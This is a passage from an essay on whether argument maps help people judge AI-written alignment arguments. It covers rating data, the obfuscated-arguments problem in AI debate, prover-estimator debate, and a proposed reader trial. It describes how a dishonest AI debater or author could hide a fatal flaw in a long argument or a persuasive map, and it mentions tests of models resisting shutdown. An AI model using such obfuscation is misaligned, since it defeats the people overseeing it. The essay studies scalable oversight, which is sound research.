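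LMCA scores measure good judgment imperfectly. Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 objections, so the scores partly measure agreement with one person. In the 2025 version of the dataset, the researchers' own long objections were almost always strong, while those by models were more often weak. A model could therefore score fairly well by recognising the writing style.

### What mapping could add

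The ratings somewhat support the idea that people can judge part of a dispute without settling the whole dispute. On one objection, raters who disagreed about whether its conclusion was true still largely agreed about its strength. But the researchers didn't ask the same people to rate the overall conclusions, so nobody knows how much easier the objections were to judge.

Smaller judgments were also not always more reliable. Suppose someone argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is bad because it fails a certain test. If the test is unimportant, this could be a successful attack on a minor claim or an unsuccessful attack on a major one. This ambiguity was so common that raters stopped trying to agree on centrality and strength separately and compared only their product. Bowkis and colleagues say that breaking up a hard task is useful only if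 each part is easier to judge than the whole, and that how often this is true in alignment research is an open question.

Mapping might do more about differences in how the LMCA raters interpreted the texts, which were their most persistent cause of disagreement. They couldn't agree which conclusion one blog post was mainly defending, even though Oesterheld, who wrote it, was one of the raters. Anyone who maps a text has to put one claim in the top box, so two readers who interpreted it differently would soon see that they were judging different arguments. A ready-made map would give them the same argument to judge, but only by imposing one interpretation of the text.

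A map can also separate the premises that people can test from those they can only discuss. The shutdown argument as a whole is conceptual, but researchers have tested whether models can foresee a shutdown and find ways to prevent it. Carlsmith notes that some once-theoretical ideas about deceptive AI have become testable as models have improved. Each premise that becomes testable leaves less for readers to settle by thought alone. This may be the best reason to map an AI's argument, because testing premises doesn't require people to get better at judging philosophy.

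### When the map comes from the same author

An AI that can write a persuasive essay can also draw a persuasive map of it, and may fill gaps in the argument without saying so. Even a faithful map, as with Glassbox, shows only the model's stated reasoning. If developers reward models for maps that reviewers like, the pressure that Bowkis and colleagues describe will apply to the maps too, and the errors that remain will be those that look fine in a diagram.

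A map can also remove useful evidence. The LMCA raters noticed that models sometimes seemed to make a correct point by accident, and the sentences that followed showed a misunderstanding of it. A mapper would naturally keep the correct point and discard the confused explanation, which would make the AI look more competent than it is. This matters if the reader is deciding how far to trust the rest of the AI's work.

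A neat map may make people trust an argument more than they should. In the Belgrade experiment, arrows changed people's ratings of arguments, and Haddon-Cave warned that elaborate safety diagrams give false comfort. Bowkis and colleagues consider better review tools, including ones that point reviewers to the most important decisions. They expect these tools won't be enough because human judgment is limited, but they don't test this.

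Readers given a list of hidden premises are also likely to make the opposite mistake and complain about each one. Under the LMCA rubric, an objection that a particular claim is unjustified gets a low strength score unless the claim is obviously suspect, and a general complaint that a text doesn't justify its claims gets zero. A reader who uses a map to find an unstated premise still needs a reason to think it false.

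Tree diagrams have a further weakness when many pieces of evidence rest on one assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each give evidence that the next AI model isn't scheming. On a map, these would look like ten independent reasons. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If those chances are independent, the probability that all ten are misleading is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and would all be misleading if it were false. If the theory has a 10% chance of being false, the probability that all ten are misleading is at least 10%.

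A mapper who noticed the shared theory could write it under all ten papers, but the tree would not help them notice it. Some safety engineers have proposed using networks of probabilities, which can show one assumption affecting several conclusions, but someone would still have to identify the assumption first.

### One flaw in a hundred steps

Debate is a way to supervise AI in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a person judges between them. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested it with people as the debaters and physics problems as the questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that contained a fatal error without giving any clue to where the error was. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

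Their simplest example is about a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number has factors, but doesn't find them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this chooses some number X and argues roughly as follows, ignoring 1 and the number itself:

1. The number has no factor up to X.
2. It has no factor above X.
3. Therefore, it has no factors.

The mapped argument is valid, its two co-premises are clear, and applying the Rabbit and Holding Hands rules reveals no missing premises. At least one premise must be false, but anyone who could reliably identify a false premise could also find the factors. The honest debater can only insist that the argument contains a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can reply that the proof that the quick test works must contain one.

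Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to cause trouble, because a judge could learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. To build one, the debater starts with an answer that may be wrong and chooses a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way, and continues until the argument is long. If the answer is wrong, the argument will probably contain some false claims, but the debater doesn't know which.

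Spot checks are little help if only one step is false. A reader who checks 5 of 100 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding it, and would have to check 90 steps for a 90% chance. The odds are better if the argument has many false steps:

| False steps out of 100 | Chance of finding at least one by checking 5 at random |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 42% |
| 30 | 84% |

Barnes and Christiano conclude that readers can rely on random checks when an argument is either short enough for them to find a single flaw or robust enough to survive unless many steps are wrong. A map can help readers recognise a robust argument by showing which reasons are independent, rather than co-premises, and so can make up for one another's failures. It doesn't help them find the false step in a chain of 100 co-premises, where every step is essential.

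People usually look hardest at the steps that seem doubtful, rather than checking at random. This works well if authors make their mistakes where the writing is vague or hurried. But if an AI's training has left mainly the mistakes that people overlook, the steps that seem doubtful may be no more likely to be false than the others.

An honest author can't solve the problem by writing everything out, because small doubts about each step add up. In the honest physics arguments, judges often needed to be at least 99% confident about a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a version of the argument that a person could check may also be too long to produce, even when the version an AI could check is short.

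Most of the alignment arguments that philosophers discuss, such as the shutdown argument, are short enough that a reader can examine every premise in a map. Obfuscation is a greater threat to a safety assessment that combines hundreds of AI-written results, or to a short argument with a premise that depends on such an assessment.

### Making the author find the error

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, respond to the problem by changing who has to find the mistake. Their debate has two roles:

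1. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims that are meant to support it.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability.
3. The prover picks one of those probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that claim in the same way, until they reach a question that a person can judge.

In the example about factors, the estimator could give each premise a probability of 50%. The prover doesn't know where the factors are either, so it can't show that any of these probabilities is wrong. The argument fails, and the estimator wins without finding the false premise. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer who can't find a bug may still suspect that a section contains one, and can ask the programmer for tests that show the section works.

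"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power than the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if the problem can be broken down into questions that people judge correctly and the prover can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims.

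Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a probability of 99.9%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%, but if each has a probability of 99%, it has a probability of about 37%. Few people can tell 99.9% from 99%, so this argument is unstable. If the conclusion needs any 60 of the 100 claims to be true, it is almost certain when each claim has a probability of 90%, and still almost certain at 85%.

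The method rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these false alarms because the method can't tell correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends on very precise estimates of vague claims. This caution is reasonable when people are deciding whether to release a dangerous system, but it could also lead them to reject a sound warning that depends on a long chain of premises.

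An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the co-authors were able to find and correct the error because the argument was a mathematical proof, which can be checked in a way that a conceptual argument can't.

The theorem is about training AI systems and doesn't show that people read arguments better in this format. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, also doubt that existing forms of debate can handle a full safety assessment. Experts will still disagree on some of the smallest questions, which are matters of judgment, and the debates have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions. Still, someone reading a map could borrow part of the idea by giving each premise a cautious probability instead of accepting every one they can't refute. They could then check whether the conclusion still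 holds and ask the author to defend the premises where a higher probability would make the most difference.

### A trial that would answer the question

Carlsmith suggests planting subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments, finding people who don't notice them, and testing whether AI assistance helps. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts problems that experts can already judge, and having one team hide errors in a set of research papers while another team uses AI to look for them. Both are only proposals, and neither is specifically about maps. The LMCA researchers tested models as judges of arguments, but they didn't test people reading AI-written arguments with and without maps.

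A direct trial could start with 40 short, AI-written arguments about goal formation and corrigibility, none of them famous and none with a serious gap that experts could find. The experts would then make a second version of each with one gap planted in it. Some gaps could resemble those in published arguments, such as a word that changes meaning or a slide from what systems *could* do to what they *will* do. Others should be gaps that a model has tried to hide, since experts may plant only the mistakes they know how to spot. Each reader would see one version of each argument, 20 flawed and 20 good.

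Researchers could run the trial without knowing whether AI systems will really resist shutdown, as long as they know that one version of the text has a gap that the other doesn't.

The researchers would randomly assign readers to seven groups:

| What readers have | Who breaks up the argument |
|---|---|
| Prose only | Nobody |
| Prose and numbered premises | The AI that wrote it |
| Prose and a diagram | The AI that wrote it |
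| Prose and numbered premises | An independent mapper |
| Prose and a diagram | An independent mapper |
| Prose and a blank list | The reader |
| Prose and a blank diagram | The reader |

The lists and diagrams from the same mapper should contain identical sentences, so that any difference between the list and diagram groups comes from the layout. For half of the flawed texts, the researchers should tell the AI author to make its map as convincing as possible. Comparing these maps with its ordinary ones would show how easily a map can hide a gap. All readers should have the same short lesson in finding premises, because a group that learned more would have an advantage.

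Every group also needs the same total time per text, including any time spent drawing. Otherwise, an apparent benefit from mapping might come only from looking longer. The LMCA ratings show how large that effect could be. Cooper's first ratings of the 52 shared objections differed from the group's final average by 0.123 on average. After Cooper double-checked most of them, before any discussion, the average difference was 0.077. Cooper could see models' ratings during the second look, but they seemed to help much less than the checking itself. Readers with only the prose should therefore spend their remaining time rereading it.

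After reading each text, readers would say whether the argument supports its conclusion, how confident they are and, if they reject the argument, where it fails. Experts who don't know which group a reader was in would judge the stated fault, perhaps with the LMCA rubric, because a reader can reject a flawed text for a bad reason and still miss the flaw. If several readers find a serious problem in a supposedly good text, the experts should reconsider whether it was good.

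Suppose readers with prose reject 12 of the 20 flawed arguments and 4 of the 20 good ones, while readers with diagrams reject 16 and 8. The diagram readers miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms, and both groups give the right verdict on 28 of the 40 texts. Researchers who study detection tasks often compare groups with this formula:

sensitivity = z(share of flawed texts rejected) − z(share of good texts rejected)

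Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The result is about 1.1 for both groups, so the diagrams in this example would have made people more suspicious but no better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

The trial would have to be large, because any benefit may be as small as the one at Carnegie Mellon. Researchers would need about 175 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, or more than 1,200 people for all seven groups. A smaller first trial, with about 525 people, could compare prose, the AI's own diagram and an independent mapper's diagram.

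There are too few alignment researchers for a trial of that size, so most readers would have to be people such as graduate students in philosophy or computer science. A smaller group of specialists should judge the same texts, because a map that helps a newcomer follow an argument may add little for someone who already knows where such arguments tend to fail.
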